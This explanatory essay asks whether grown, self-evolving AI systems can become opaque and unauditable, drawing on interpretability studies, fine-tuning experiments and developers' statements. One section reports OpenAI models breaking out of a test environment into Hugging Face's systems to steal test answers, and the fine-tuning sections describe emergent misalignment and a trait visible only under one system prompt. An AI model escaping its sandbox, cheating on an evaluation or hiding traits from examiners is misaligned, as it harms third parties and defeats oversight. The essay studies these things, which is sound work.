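# Could a Self-Evolving AI Become an Intelligence That Humans Cannot Understand or Audit?

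## The question and the argument behind it

Engineers choose an architecture, data and some goals for a modern AI system, and an automatic process of trial and correction then finds inner workings that meet those goals. Nobody writes these workings line by line. A system made this way is a *grown system*. AI systems now supply an increasing share of the data and goals too, which has strengthened an old worry that the process might produce a mind people can talk with but can't understand or audit.

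The proposal to make a machine this way dates from the first years of electronic computing. In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, the paper that introduced what people now call the Turing test, the British mathematician Alan Turing (1950) estimated that a machine able to pass for a human in typed conversation might need up to a billion binary digits of storage. He could write about a thousand digits of program a day, so at his rate the job would take about sixty people fifty years, if they discarded none of their work. He suggested instead writing a program for a child's mind, which he hoped would be small, and educating it. The experimenter would teach one such *child machine*, see how well it learned, then try another. Turing compared this process to evolution, with the experimenter's judgement replacing natural selection. He expected it to be faster than evolution, because an experimenter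 who can trace the cause of a weakness can choose the next change deliberately.

Near the end of the paper, Turing noted that the teacher of a learning machine "will often be very largely ignorant of quite what is going on inside", though still able to some extent to predict what it will do. In ordinary computing, by contrast, the programmer aimed at a clear mental picture of the machine's state at every moment. Turing did not seem troubled by the difference, but he had separated seeing how a machine works from knowing what it will do, which later writers often treat as the same.

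Ten years later, Norbert Wiener (1960) warned that the teacher's ignorance could be dangerous in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*. Wiener, a mathematician at MIT, had founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines. His main example was an IBM program that played checkers. The simplest game-playing programs score each possible move by adding up a few quantities, such as pieces gained or lost and how freely the pieces can move, each weighted by its importance. A learning program also reviews past games and looks for the weights that best fit the games it won. After 10 to 20 hours of play, the checkers program could beat its programmer.

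Wiener granted that people can understand the behaviour of any machine they build "sooner or later", but he worried that they might understand it too late. A machine that works much faster than its makers may finish its task long before anyone understands how it did so, and criticism after the fact cannot prevent the damage. His warning depends on how fast the machine works compared with how fast people can understand it, so it would hold even if humans could in principle understand every machine.

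Arthur Samuel, the IBM engineer who wrote the checkers program, disagreed flatly. In a reply that *Science* printed that September, excerpted in Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes*, he held that, malfunctions aside, "nothing comes out which has not been put in". He held that any intentions a machine appears to have are the programmer's own, or follow from them by rules the programmer laid down. Commenting later on an earlier paper of Wiener's, Samuel still wrote of an "obsession with the dangers of automation". Both men accepted that Samuel had chosen the quantities and the rule for adjusting their importance, and that the program had found the adjustment. They differed over whether an adjustment that nobody had worked out beforehand counts as something "put in".

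### How training works

Like Samuel's program, today's neural networks learn by adjusting numbers. A neural network is a long chain of simple arithmetic. At each stage, it multiplies the incoming numbers by other numbers, adds up the results, and passes the sums to the next stage. The adjustable multipliers are its *weights*, and they determine whether the network produces fluent prose or gibberish. Researchers do not know how to choose good weights in advance. As Quanta Magazine's *Why Language Models Are So Hard To Understand* explains, they start with random weights, and a separate algorithm adjusts them after each attempt to make the correct answer a little more likely.

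One such nudge can easily be worked out by hand for a network with a single weight, whose output is the weight times the input. The weight starts at 2, the input is 3, and the target (the output the trainer wants) is 9. The network outputs 2 × 3 = 6, which is 3 below the target. A common measure of error is the square of this difference, so the error is 3² = 9.

To decide which way to move the weight, the algorithm works out how fast the error changes as the weight changes. That rate is

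2 × (output − target) × input = 2 × (6 − 9) × 3 = −18.

The minus sign means that raising the weight lowers the error. The algorithm then moves the weight against the rate by a small fraction of it, the step size. With a step size of 0.01,

new weight = 2 − 0.01 × (−18) = 2.18.

The network now gives 2.18 × 3 = 6.54, and the error has dropped from 9 to 2.46², or about 6.05. Each further step closes 18 per cent of the remaining distance to the ideal weight of 3, so after twenty steps the weight is about 2.98. A person picked the input, the target and the step size, but the final weight came from the repeated updates.

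The lack of a designer doesn't make this network hard to understand, since anyone can see that it multiplies by roughly three. Much larger networks are harder to understand. *Kimi K2* (2025) describes a language model with 1 trillion weights, trained on 15.5 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words). The later Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion weights, according to Kimi (2026), the site of the Chinese developer Moonshot AI, which planned to put all of them online for anyone to download. Reading those 2.8 trillion weights at one per second would take a person about 89,000 years.

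The number of correction steps is also large, though smaller than the number of weights. *Think Twice* (2026), the technical report on a pair of models called Metis-1.6, reports that one of them was trained in 219,280 steps on about 805 billion tokens. If the model went through the data once, each step combined the corrections from about 3.7 million tokens. Each step computes a rate for every weight, as the worked example did for one, and then adjusts all the weights at the same time.

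Training a language model usually begins with *pretraining* on text. The network receives a passage and assigns a probability to every possible next token. The standard error is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave the token that actually came next. This is about 2.3 if the probability was one in ten, and about 0.7 if it was one in two. The procedure includes no explicit rules about grammar, chemistry or how people argue. But a network that picks up some of each will predict text better, so the corrections favour weights that hold this knowledge, in whatever form.

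*Reinforcement learning* usually comes later, and strengthens whatever behaviour earned a higher score. A developer might have the pretrained model write many attempts at a mathematics problem, then run a program that checks the final answers. Training then makes the word sequences in the successful attempts more probable and those in the failures less probable. Turing described the same principle for the child machine, which should become more likely to repeat whatever came shortly before a reward and less likely to repeat whatever came shortly before a punishment.

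Turing also saw the weakness of teaching by reward and punishment. If the teacher has no other way to communicate, the pupil can receive no more information than the number of rewards and punishments given. A child learning a poem this way would have to guess the text and take a blow for each wrong guess. Turing therefore wanted to add other, "unemotional" channels. Pretraining on text fills that role fairly well, because every token in the data provides a correction. Reinforcement learning may give a single score to an answer thousands of words long. That score shows whether the attempt succeeded but very little about how it should have gone, which leaves a good deal of room for methods that no person had in mind.

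Reinforcement learning has also taught models to use a *chain of thought*, the text a model writes for itself while working towards an answer. The model may try an approach, find a mistake, back up and try something else, all in ordinary sentences. People can read these sentences to follow the work in a way they can't by looking at the weights. They may not get a full or accurate picture, because the text is one product of the network's computation and need not describe the rest.

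The computation that turns inputs into outputs is the network's *mechanism*. Researchers can read every weight and record the activity of each component as the network handles a sentence. Quanta Magazine compares this to having a perfect map of a person's brain with an electrode on every neuron, and adds that the numbers still "don't add up to an explanation". Martin Wattenberg, a researcher at Harvard University, told the magazine that the work resembles gardening, in that a person can plant a tomato seed, water it and weed around it without knowing how a tomato plant works. A system is *opaque* to a person who cannot follow its mechanism, even when nobody has hidden anything.

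### Pachocki's "An Alien Mind"

By 2026 the people in charge of building such systems were saying much the same in public. Jakub Pachocki (2026), chief scientist of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, wrote in *An Alien Mind*, an essay of 6 September, that AI is "grown more than designed". He described it as, to a first approximation, the product of one simple optimisation step repeated many times with a vast amount of computing power. The result is a system that works through abstract concepts and can simulate aspects of human behaviour. Researchers can find small mechanisms inside it, work Pachocki likens to neuroscience, but as with the brain, "its overall action evades a description we can fully understand".

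In the essay, Pachocki also describes OpenAI's large training runs as experiments whose results sometimes surprise the people who run them and become harder to interpret as the systems grow more capable. He argues that because machine intelligence comes from a fundamentally different process than human intelligence, nobody can assume that it follows human principles by default or extends them to new situations as a human would. He says the field has no satisfactory theory of *generalisation*, meaning how a trained system behaves in situations that its training did not contain, and he doubts that researchers will develop one soon without help from more powerful AI. He expects the systems of the next few years to "increasingly drive their own development", and he reports that OpenAI is becoming less able to rely on reading its models' chains of thought.

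Dario Amodei, the head of OpenAI's rival Anthropic, has made a similar point to Pachocki's. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2025) quotes him calling this lack of understanding "essentially unprecedented in the history of technology". Anthropic said in a statement to Axios that its researchers had made significant strides on the problem.

Pachocki and Amodei's testimony is good evidence that the builders lack a full account of how their models work today, but much weaker evidence that no such account is possible. They know the largest models better than almost anyone, and admitting that they do not understand their own product is not an obvious way to sell it. Still, talk of a mind beyond human grasp can make the product sound more impressive, and Pachocki bases his expectation of self-improvement on "internal results" that outsiders cannot inspect.

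Pachocki also does not accept the most pessimistic conclusion a reader might draw from the essay, that nobody can check these systems at all. He calls the problems with reading chains of thought "not necessarily insurmountable". He wants binding safety standards, with slowdowns until they exist. He names a network of outside auditors as one possible enforcer, which would make little sense if he thought checking was impossible.

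### The argument in seven premises

Put together and pushed to its end, the worry becomes an argument with seven numbered premises, the last of which is also its conclusion:

1. The inputs that people choose leave the inner mechanism open. People pick a system's *developmental inputs* (its architecture, data, tasks, rewards and written principles), and training finds a mechanism that nobody picked.
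2. Self-evolution shrinks the human share. A *self-evolving system* produces part of its own later training data, tasks, rewards or code, so people choose less of what forms it.
3. The result may be *alien*, that is, unlike a human mind in origin, concepts, aims or ways of reasoning.
4. People may then be unable to *comprehend* it: to hold an account of the mechanism that a person can follow and use to predict new behaviour.
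5. Conversation does not reveal the mechanism, however fluent and friendly the system's answers are, including its answers about itself.
6. Nobody can adequately *audit* it, where to audit means to check a specific claim about a system against evidence the checker did not have to take on trust.
7. So people should not trust it.

Turing, Wiener and Pachocki each supply parts of this argument. Turing also described an early version of self-evolution. In a 1947 lecture quoted in Tech Monitor's *20th of February, 1947*, he imagined a machine whose instructions could modify themselves until they had "altered out of all recognition" while the machine kept doing worthwhile calculations.

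In 2026 that partly describes practice, though people are still heavily involved. An early version of Kimi K3 did most of its own development team's work on optimising kernels, the low-level programs that run on AI chips. Fortune (2026) reported in September that, according to OpenAI, people still set the company's research priorities and decide whether to scale, pause or deploy a system. OpenAI also said that more than half of the successful tasks that took its AI agents four to eight hours had needed at least one human intervention. Both accounts come from the companies themselves, and neither measures how much of a finished model's character comes from human choices.

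Two of the premises contain the word "may", and the argument depends on how strongly one reads it. A weak "may" is enough to show that a self-evolving AI *could* become an intelligence beyond human understanding, since that is a claim about possibility. The conclusion about trust, however, is advice about actual systems, so it needs either evidence that a given system has become alien and opaque in a way that matters, or a reason to think that nobody could tell if it had.

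Understanding an AI and auditing it are different, and either is possible without the other. The Metis-1.6 developers published a fingerprint of their training data, a short string that would almost certainly change if anyone altered a single character. They also searched that data for runs of thirteen tokens that matched their test questions, to check that the model had not seen the answers in advance. Someone with the data and the tests could recompute the fingerprint and repeat the search without knowing how the model works. This would be a real audit of one narrow claim, but it would not establish that the model was trained on that data. Establishing that would require records of the training run, but still no understanding of the model's inner workings.

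The reverse case arises whenever a company runs a model on its own computers. Even if researchers published a complete and readable explanation of how the model works, a customer could understand it and still have no way to check that the model answering their questions was the one explained.

Turing wrote a small program for the computer at Manchester, using only 1,000 units of storage, that answered any sixteen-figure number with another within two seconds. He defied anyone to learn enough from the replies to predict the answer to a number they had not yet tried. Turing presumably understood the program perfectly well, so questioning a system can fail to reveal a mechanism that somebody understands. The example offers little evidence about what a person can learn by questioning a system that speaks English and has not been instructed to confuse them.

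Other premises can also hold or fail separately. The one-weight network is a grown system that a schoolchild can understand, so growth alone does not produce opacity. Opacity does not require self-evolution either, because a network that people trained entirely on human writing can be as hard to follow as any other. Samuel's program surprised its human opponents with its strategy, yet anyone could have looked up how much importance it gave to the mobility of its pieces, because a person had chosen and named that quantity before the learning began. A mind can also be both familiar and opaque. Neuroscientists have no full description of how a human brain produces a decision, yet people understand one another in the everyday sense because they share needs, bodies and a long common history.

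The last step, from "nobody can adequately audit it" to "people should not trust it", requires the assumption that trust depends on an audit, or at least that nothing else can take an audit's place. People rely on colleagues and doctors whose inner workings they could never inspect, on other grounds such as their past conduct and the penalties for betrayal. It is an open question which of those grounds would apply to a machine.

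## What human-chosen inputs settle and what they leave open

Premise 1 is that people choose a system's developmental inputs, but those choices do not settle its mechanism. A trainer might hope to settle how the system behaves on its training cases, how it behaves on other cases, and which mechanism produces the behaviour, but training directly checks only the first.

The trainer of the one-weight network supplied the input 3 and the target 9. Tripling the input and squaring it both fit that example, but they give 12 and 16 for an input of 4. The network could only learn to triple, because an architecture with a single fixed multiplier cannot square every input. So the choice of architecture settled a question that the data had left open, whether or not the trainer thought about it.

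Even fixing a network's behaviour for every possible input can leave its mechanism undetermined. Suppose the network multiplies its input by two weights, one after the other. The pairs 1 and 3, 2 and 1.5, and −1 and −3 all triple every number, so no test of the outputs could tell them apart. These differences are harmless. Premise 1 becomes worrying if training leaves undetermined differences that change what the system does in a new situation, or that someone would have to know about to predict what it does.

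### Adding on a clock face

Researchers have looked for such differences in clock arithmetic, a task small enough to check completely. On a 12-hour clock, 9 + 5 gives 2 because the count restarts after 12. The networks in these experiments often learn a clock with 59 numbers, which allows only 59 × 59 = 3,481 questions. The training data contain sums and their answers, but nothing about how to compute them.

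*The Clock and the Pizza* (Zhong, Liu and colleagues, 2023) starts from a discovery by Neel Nanda and colleagues, who found that a trained network added numbers by rotation. Such a network gives each number a pair of coordinates, and training moves these until the numbers sit around a circle like the hours on a clock. On a 12-hour clock, each hour takes up 30°, so 9 is at 270° and 5 is at 150°. Adding these angles gives 420°, which is one full turn plus 60°, the position of 2.

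The network holds coordinates and has no direct access to angles. But the coordinates of a point on the circle are the cosine and sine of its angle, and two formulas from school trigonometry combine them:

cos(270° + 150°) = cos 270° × cos 150° − sin 270° × sin 150° = 0 × (−0.87) − (−1) × 0.5 = 0.5

sin(270° + 150°) = sin 270° × cos 150° + cos 270° × sin 150° = (−1) × (−0.87) + 0 × 0.5 = 0.87

The point (0.5, 0.87) lies at 60°. The network scores every possible answer by how well its position matches this point, and 2 gets the highest score.

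Rotation requires the network to multiply the coordinates of one number by those of the other. It can do this with *attention*, the part of a language-model architecture that sets how much each position in the input draws on the others. Zhong and colleagues also trained a network with attention fixed at a constant value, so it could not use attention to multiply. The network still learned to answer every question correctly.

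They concluded that the network used a different method, which they named the Pizza because it works inside the circle instead of around the rim. The network averages the two points. The midpoint of 9 and 5 is (−0.43, −0.25), which lies in the direction 210°. Doubling that angle gives 420°, which again corresponds to 2. Every pair that adds up to 2, such as 1 and 1, 12 and 2, or 9 and 5, has its midpoint on the same line through the centre. The network therefore only has to find which line the midpoint is nearest, and it can do that without multiplying the inputs together.

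The Pizza method has a weak spot that rotation lacks. If two numbers sit opposite each other, such as 1 and 7 or 2 and 8, their midpoint is the centre of the circle, which lies on every line. A clock with 59 numbers has no exact opposites, but near-opposites cause similar trouble. The network compensated by using several circles with the numbers in different orders. When Zhong and colleagues restricted it to one circle, its accuracy fell to 32.8 per cent; with three, it was 91.4 per cent. The weak spot was also evidence for the method, because a formula that included it accounted for about 99 per cent of the variation in the network's scores on each isolated circle, against about 75 per cent for the rotation formula.

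Zhong and colleagues could switch networks from the Pizza method to rotation by increasing the strength of attention. The switch happened across a fairly sharp boundary, with perfect accuracy on both sides. Many networks seemed to use neither method. By a strict measure, only about 34 per cent of the one-layer networks had arranged the numbers in circles. Others had arranged them along lines or three-dimensional curves, which the researchers left for later study.

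This is now much weaker evidence than it first seemed that the same data can produce quite different mechanisms. McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, argued that both methods carry out a single, more abstract procedure, similar to an old theorem about remainders. If someone picks a number from 0 to 90 and reveals that it leaves 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13, it must be 10, though each clue alone leaves many candidates. In the trained networks, each group of neurons responds to a loose band of candidates, and the bands overlap at the right answer. McCracken and colleagues compare the two methods to two programs that run the same search but store their data differently.

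That December, in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) examined networks that Zhong and colleagues had trained. They found that the supposed rotation network had the same disc-shaped internal structure as the Pizza one. Across hundreds of newly trained networks, the two designs were almost indistinguishable. The researchers concluded that rotation is possible in theory but "does not occur naturally in practice". A design that keeps the two numbers' coordinates side by side, without adding them, did differ. Its first layer formed the surface of a doughnut, which takes four dimensions to describe here, while the disc takes two. The researchers regard the disc as a flattened doughnut, so even this difference may be one of degree.

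The 2023 result is therefore a poor example of two unrelated algorithms growing from the same data. It still shows that the architecture, which people choose, can determine what the data don't. That is a problem for premise 1 if "open" means that the human-chosen inputs don't determine the mechanism, since on this task they seem to determine its broad shape. But nobody who chose those inputs knew which shape they would produce, and researchers argued about it for more than two years, even though there are only 3,481 possible questions to give the network.

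Some of the openness may lie in the explanations. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025), researchers searched small trained networks for circuits, subsets of components that could account for a behaviour. Several different circuits in the same network reproduced its behaviour with no error, and a single circuit could support more than one valid interpretation. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) similarly found that, in pretrained language models from three families, more than one group of neurons could be enough to produce the same behaviour. If two research teams explain a network differently, both explanations may have passed the usual tests.

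### A circuit that used more than its wiring

An unforeseen mechanism can also determine where a system stops working. Adrian Thompson of the University of Sussex showed this with a circuit described in *An Evolved Circuit, Intrinsic in Silicon, Entwined with Physics* (1997). The circuit had to tell a 1 kHz tone from a 10 kHz tone by putting out a steady low voltage for one and a steady high voltage for the other. Thompson used a chip that a computer can rewire by writing to its memory, and limited the circuit to a corner of 100 cells. The circuit had no clock for timing the tones, and each cell reacts within a few nanoseconds, about a hundred thousand times faster than the tones repeat. Many people thought the task impossible under these conditions.

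The search started from 50 random strings of 1,800 bits, each describing one way to wire the corner of the chip. A computer loaded each string onto the real chip, played it ten half-second tones and scored how well the output separated them. It then bred the next 50 strings, favouring higher scorers and adding a few random changes. None of the first 50 showed any ability at the task. By about generation 4,100, the best circuit had no visible faults. The full run of 5,000 generations took two to three weeks.

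To find which cells the finished circuit used, Thompson froze cells at constant values and checked whether performance dropped. Only 32 of the 100 cells mattered. Some of those 32 had no wired path to the output, yet freezing one of them badly degraded the circuit's performance. Thompson suspected that such cells affected their neighbours through the power-supply wiring or electromagnetic coupling. A human designer works with the chip's intended logic and treats these effects as nuisances, but the search scored circuits only on their output, so it could produce ones that relied on them.

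The laboratory's temperature became a developmental input, although nobody had chosen it as one. The circuit worked perfectly over the roughly 10-degree range the chip had been exposed to during the search, but its output became unsteady when Thompson heated the chip with a 60-watt bulb or cooled it by opening the laboratory windows on a breezy evening. On another part of the same chip, the best circuit lost about 7 per cent of its score.

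The search scored Thompson's circuit on only two tones, but the circuit also responded consistently to other frequencies. It treated everything above about 4.5 kHz like the high tone and everything below about 1.6 kHz like the low one. After the circuit was moved to a new part of the chip, another 100 generations restored perfect performance. To make such circuits reliable, Thompson planned to score each candidate on about ten chips at different temperatures and voltages. Fewer mechanisms could pass that test, but nobody would need to understand the one that did.

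### When the same behaviour hides different insides

Changes in conditions exposed what was unusual about Thompson's circuit. *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) compares two networks that give the same output for every possible input. Each network takes a pixel's position and returns its colour, so the full picture it draws, a skull in both cases, is a complete record of its behaviour.

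The original came from Picbreeder, a website where visitors bred pictures over many generations by picking the ones they liked from sets of 15. Kumar and colleagues then took a network with the same architecture but random weights and trained it in the ordinary way to copy the skull pixel by pixel. In the bred network, left-right symmetry appears early and persists through the layers, and a single weight may control something recognisable, such as how far the mouth opens. In the trained copy, symmetry appears only at the end, after 12 layers of what looks like patchwork, and changing a single weight distorts the picture.

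The comparison covers small networks and one kind of picture, with a few further examples, and Kumar and colleagues do not claim that all ordinary training produces patchwork. Their evidence from language models is more limited. In all three trials, GPT-3, a model from 2020, correctly added three pencils, two pens and four erasers, but gave 10 as the total of three chickens, two ducks and four geese. This suggests that the model uses separate mechanisms for what should be one skill. Kumar and colleagues acknowledge that such errors can disappear as models grow, but argue that the separate mechanisms could remain, since the copied skull shows no errors either.

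The skulls do show how a difference that no test of outputs could reveal might matter later. Further training changes the weights, and the same change can open the mouth in one network and wreck the face in the other. Language models routinely undergo further training, called *fine-tuning*, in which a developer trains a finished model on a smaller, specialised set of examples.

### Two surprises from fine-tuning

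*Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) recounts an experiment by Betley and colleagues in which fine-tuning on one narrow task changed models' behavior broadly. The training examples showed an assistant writing computer code with security holes. The models learned to write insecure code, as expected, but they also began to give toxic and otherwise harmful responses to general questions. Betley and colleagues called this effect *emergent misalignment*. It was strongest in OpenAI's GPT-4o and Alibaba's coding model Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct.

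Models trained on secure code did not show this effect, so it was not simply a result of more training. Models trained on insecure code presented as educational did not show it either, although they still practised writing flawed code, in a setting that made it legitimate. The original examples may also have taught the models something about what kind of assistant would give such code to someone who hadn't asked for it, or they may have weakened the models' earlier safety training. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* favours the second explanation, and its subtitle describes the effect as narrow fine-tuning that "erodes safety alignment". Under either explanation, the developers' choice of examples settled how the models wrote code but left their wider conduct to depend on a connection that nobody had intended. The educational version also shows that a modest change to the inputs was enough to prevent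 the harm.

A trait can also pass through data that seem unrelated to it, which Cloud and colleagues (2025) called *subliminal learning*. Nief, Fu and colleagues repeated the experiment in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026). They told one copy of a model, the teacher, that it loved cats, and had it continue sequences of random three-digit numbers. They discarded any output that contained anything except numbers and separators. Then they fine-tuned a second copy, the student, on 10,000 of the remaining examples, without the instruction about cats. When they asked the student 50 questions such as "What is your favourite animal?", 100 times each, its answer was often "cat".

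A network with two weights, *a* and *b*, shows why it matters that teacher and student start as the same model. Let the strength of the trait be *a* and the network's answer to a number question be *a* + *b*. Teacher and student both begin with *a* = 1 and *b* = 1. Someone then raises the teacher's *a* to 2, so its number answer becomes 3. The student's number answer is still 2, and the trainer corrects it towards 3. Both weights affect the answer equally, so training raises each to 1.5. The student's trait has moved halfway to the teacher's, although the training data contained only number answers.

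Suppose an unrelated student starts with *a* = 1 and *b* = 3. Its number answer is 4, which is too high, so training lowers both weights by 0.5. Its trait falls to 0.5, further from the teacher's than before. The same data pushed the two students in opposite directions. The effect of training data depends on the weights already in the network, which a person cannot see by reading the data.

The toy example also suggests why the effect might be fragile. If a hundred weights contributed equally to the number answer, each would need to rise by only 0.01 to correct the same error, and the trait would hardly move. Real fine-tuning often restricts how the weights may change, using a method called LoRA. It freezes the original weights *W*₀ and trains two thin matrices, *B* and *A*, whose product it adds on top:

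*W* = *W*₀ + (α/*r*) *BA*

Here α sets the size of the change and *r*, the rank, sets how thin the matrices are. For a block of 1,000 × 1,000 weights, full fine-tuning can adjust a million numbers separately, while LoRA at rank 8 adjusts 16,000.

Nief and colleagues found that the trait came through only within a middle range of ranks, which differed from animal to animal, and vanished with full fine-tuning. For wolves, the model's baseline rate was 8.9 per cent. After training by a wolf-loving teacher, the rate was 1.0 per cent at rank 2, 50.4 per cent at rank 32 and 10.3 per cent at rank 512. It also depended heavily on the system prompt, the standing instruction placed before each conversation. These are the rates of "wolf" answers at rank 32:

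| System prompt during fine-tuning | Tested with the Qwen prompt | Tested with no prompt | Tested with the ChatGPT prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| "You are Qwen…" | 50.4% | 12.9% | 19.9% |
| "You are ChatGPT…" | 0.7% | 13.0% | 95.7% |
| None | 2.3% | 16.0% | 18.8% |

All the students in the table are copies of the same Qwen model. One of them, fine-tuned with the ChatGPT prompt, named wolves nearly every time under that prompt but almost never under Qwen's own prompt. An examiner who used only Qwen's prompt would have found nothing wrong.

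These results make subliminal learning seem much less likely to be a general way for traits to spread between models, but they don't rule it out. The trait vanished with full fine-tuning in smaller, openly available models, whereas Cloud and colleagues found the effect most reliably in GPT-4o and the GPT-4.1 models, which they fine-tuned through OpenAI's service. OpenAI does not disclose how that service changes the weights.

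### The Hugging Face incident

In 2026, a gap like the one in the fine-tuning experiments, between what training had covered and how models behaved elsewhere, had consequences outside the laboratory. According to Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism*, a group of OpenAI models broke out of their test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, to steal the answers to a test they were taking. Platformer called it the first publicly known case of an autonomous AI system devising and carrying out such an attack.

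OpenAI at first treated the episode mainly as a security problem. Its *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* later attributed the episode to models "resorting to misaligned strategies to solve hard tasks" and identified a highly capable research model, used only inside the company, as the main driver. The episode remains the most severe activity of its kind that OpenAI has identified from its models.

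In the essay "An Alien Mind", Pachocki discusses the incident as a failure of generalisation. The models kept to one boundary by not trying to manipulate people into helping them, but they took other actions outside their task that went against the spirit of values they had learned "in other settings". Pachocki separates *goal alignment* (whether a system tries to accomplish the goal it was given) from *value alignment* (whether it acts reasonably on broad principles when goals conflict or the situation is new). In those terms, the models pursued the goal of solving the task so hard that they overrode the values.

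Pachocki does not say why the boundary against manipulation held. Training may have covered manipulation more thoroughly than other kinds of overreach, or taught the boundary in a form that carried over better. Manipulating people may also not have helped with this task, in which case the task never really tested the boundary. The account comes from the company that built the models, and it describes a single episode. It is good evidence that teaching a principle in some settings does not guarantee that models will follow it in others, but weak evidence about which principles will last.

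### How much the inputs do fix

Even so, the task can constrain what training produces, and the clock networks are again the clearest case. *Beyond Neural Collapse* (2026) cites seven studies, from 2022 to 2025, in which networks learning clock arithmetic arranged the numbers in a circle, and it treats this as a robust regularity. No one specified the circle, but clock arithmetic repeats after a fixed count, and a circle is a natural way to represent that.

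McCracken and colleagues also estimated how complicated the mechanism needs to be. A network can lay the numbers out on several circles, each with a different step between neighbouring numbers. If the step sizes are random, their formula gives the number of circles needed for an even chance that the right answer will outscore every other answer by more than a tenth of the highest possible score. That number is four for a clock of 59 numbers and seven for a clock of 3,481. It grows with the logarithm of the clock's size, and they found the same slow growth when they trained networks on clocks of many sizes. So at least on this task, people who know the inputs can predict a good deal about the mechanism without examining the network's internals.

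How far this carries over to language models is unclear, because internet text lacks the single rule and symmetry of clock arithmetic. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues hope that similar networks learn similar mechanisms in general, but they list the restriction to clock arithmetic as a notable limitation of their work.

The inputs to a language model also include written principles. In one common method, developers write a document describing how the model should behave, and another AI system grades the model's actions against it during reinforcement learning. Pachocki calls this approach "very effective in the average case" and a core part of how companies make modern assistants. In a second method, developers try to build on good conduct already in the pretraining text, or in extra text written for the purpose. Pachocki reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra is significantly better aligned than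 the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, though the essay gives no measurements.

Both methods have limits consistent with the experiments above. Grading against written principles depends on which situations the graders covered, much as Thompson's circuit depended on the temperatures in the laboratory. Later training on very hard objectives can weaken the good conduct a model learned in pretraining, and the model may learn to use respectable-sounding reasoning to justify whatever achieves the goal. Principles do shape conduct, and may shape most of it on ordinary requests, but they are least dependable in unfamiliar situations and under strong pressure to succeed, where people would most like to rely on them.

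People who say that AI systems are grown are trying to describe this mixture of control and ignorance. In *Is ChatGPT "grown, not made"?*, Sean Trott accepts that the phrase is a quick way to explain how people can create something without fully understanding it. But Trott has reservations about using it uncritically, because it does not convey what people fail to understand, or why.

Trott notes the familiar problem that people can have a model's weights without knowing how they produce behaviour, and also points to abilities that nobody explicitly trained. No good theory predicts which ones to expect. Trott imagines a machine of cogs and levers that its builders train to emit certain patterns of exhaust fumes. It turns out to have learned to drive.

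The comparison with gardening, which Wattenberg drew too, also understates how much people contribute. A tomato seed carries most of the instructions for making a tomato plant, while the gardener supplies water and soil. A network starts from random weights, so nearly everything specific in it has to come from the architecture, the data and the rewards. A developer who dislikes the result can change only one of these and train again, as Betley and colleagues did when they presented the same kind of insecure code as educational. Trott prefers to say that engineers know what they train a model to do and how they train it, but not always why it ends up doing other things, or how it does them.

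## What changes when the system shapes its own development

According to Premise 2, self-evolution reduces the human share in forming a system. Whether this is true depends on what one counts. For example, a system can generate all of its own training data while people alone control its goal, or it can rewrite most of its own code without changing any of its weights.

Gao, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Self-Evolving Agents*, offer notation that helps to keep these cases apart. An *agent* is an AI system that acts, usually by operating software, as well as answering. They write Π for the whole agent: its model, its prompts and memories, its tools, and the structure connecting them. After a task there is a record of what the agent did, τ, and some feedback, *r*. A self-evolving strategy *f* uses both to produce a changed agent:

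*f*(Π, τ, *r*) = Π′

A separate function, *U*, scores how well each version performs. Everything inside Π can change while people keep *f* and *U* fixed. Gao and colleagues count a system as self-evolving only if its changes last, come from its own experience and involve some exploration it starts itself. They treat evolution without human intervention as an aspiration and include much weaker forms in their survey.

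### Learning from its own play

AlphaZero, which David Silver and colleagues at DeepMind introduced in 2017, learned chess, shogi and Go by playing against itself. People gave it the rules, a network architecture and a search method, but no human games.

AlphaZero's network takes a position and produces a probability for each legal move and an estimate of the result between −1 (a loss) and 1 (a win). Before each move, a search explores about 800 continuations, concentrating on those the network rates highly. The search usually produces better move probabilities than the network alone. When the game ends, training adjusts the network to bring its probabilities closer to the search's and its estimate closer to the actual result.

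Suppose the network gives a move a probability of 40 per cent and estimates the result at 0.2, where 1 is a win. The search raises the move's probability to 70 per cent, and the player wins. The squared error in the estimate is (1 − 0.2)² = 0.64, so training raises the estimate. It also raises the network's probability for the move, to bring it closer to the search's 70 per cent. The better network then improves the next search, which gives the network a harder target.

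AlphaZero played about 44 million training games of chess in nine hours. After about four hours, it overtook Stockfish, the leading conventional chess program at the time. In a later 1,000-game match against Stockfish, it won 155 games, lost 6 and drew the rest.

AlphaZero learned chess without any human games in its training data. People still supplied the whole definition of success, and it was a very good one, because any win under the rules of chess is one that a chess player would accept. But people lost a source they could question. When a program copies masters' games, the masters can explain their moves. AlphaZero's training games were lists of moves without reasons, and researchers later had to analyze its network to find the chess concepts it had learned.

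### Reasoning that became hard to read

A language model can write out its reasoning, while a game-playing system outputs only moves, so language models offer a more direct test of whether learning without human examples makes a system harder for people to understand. In January 2025 the Chinese developer DeepSeek described R1-Zero, a pretrained model further trained by reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. DeepSeek skipped the usual stage in which a model first imitates worked solutions. It rewarded the model for correct final answers and for placing its reasoning between two markers, but not for making that reasoning readable.

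R1-Zero's accuracy on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students, rose from 15.6 to 71.0 per cent during training. Its chains of thought grew longer, and it began to recheck its own steps. Its reasoning was also hard to read and sometimes switched between languages within a single solution.

DeepSeek first fine-tuned the successor, R1, on thousands of readable examples. It then added a language reward, equal to the share of words in the intended language, to the reward for correct answers. DeepSeek reported that the language reward slightly reduced the model's performance.

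R1-Zero is good evidence for a narrow version of premise 2. People chose its problems and its answer checker, so it controlled very little of its own development, yet its reasoning still became harder to read when nothing in the reward favored readability. However, it would be wrong to call its mix of English and Chinese an alien language, and the problem was easy to fix.

 Someone who reads both languages could have followed much of it.

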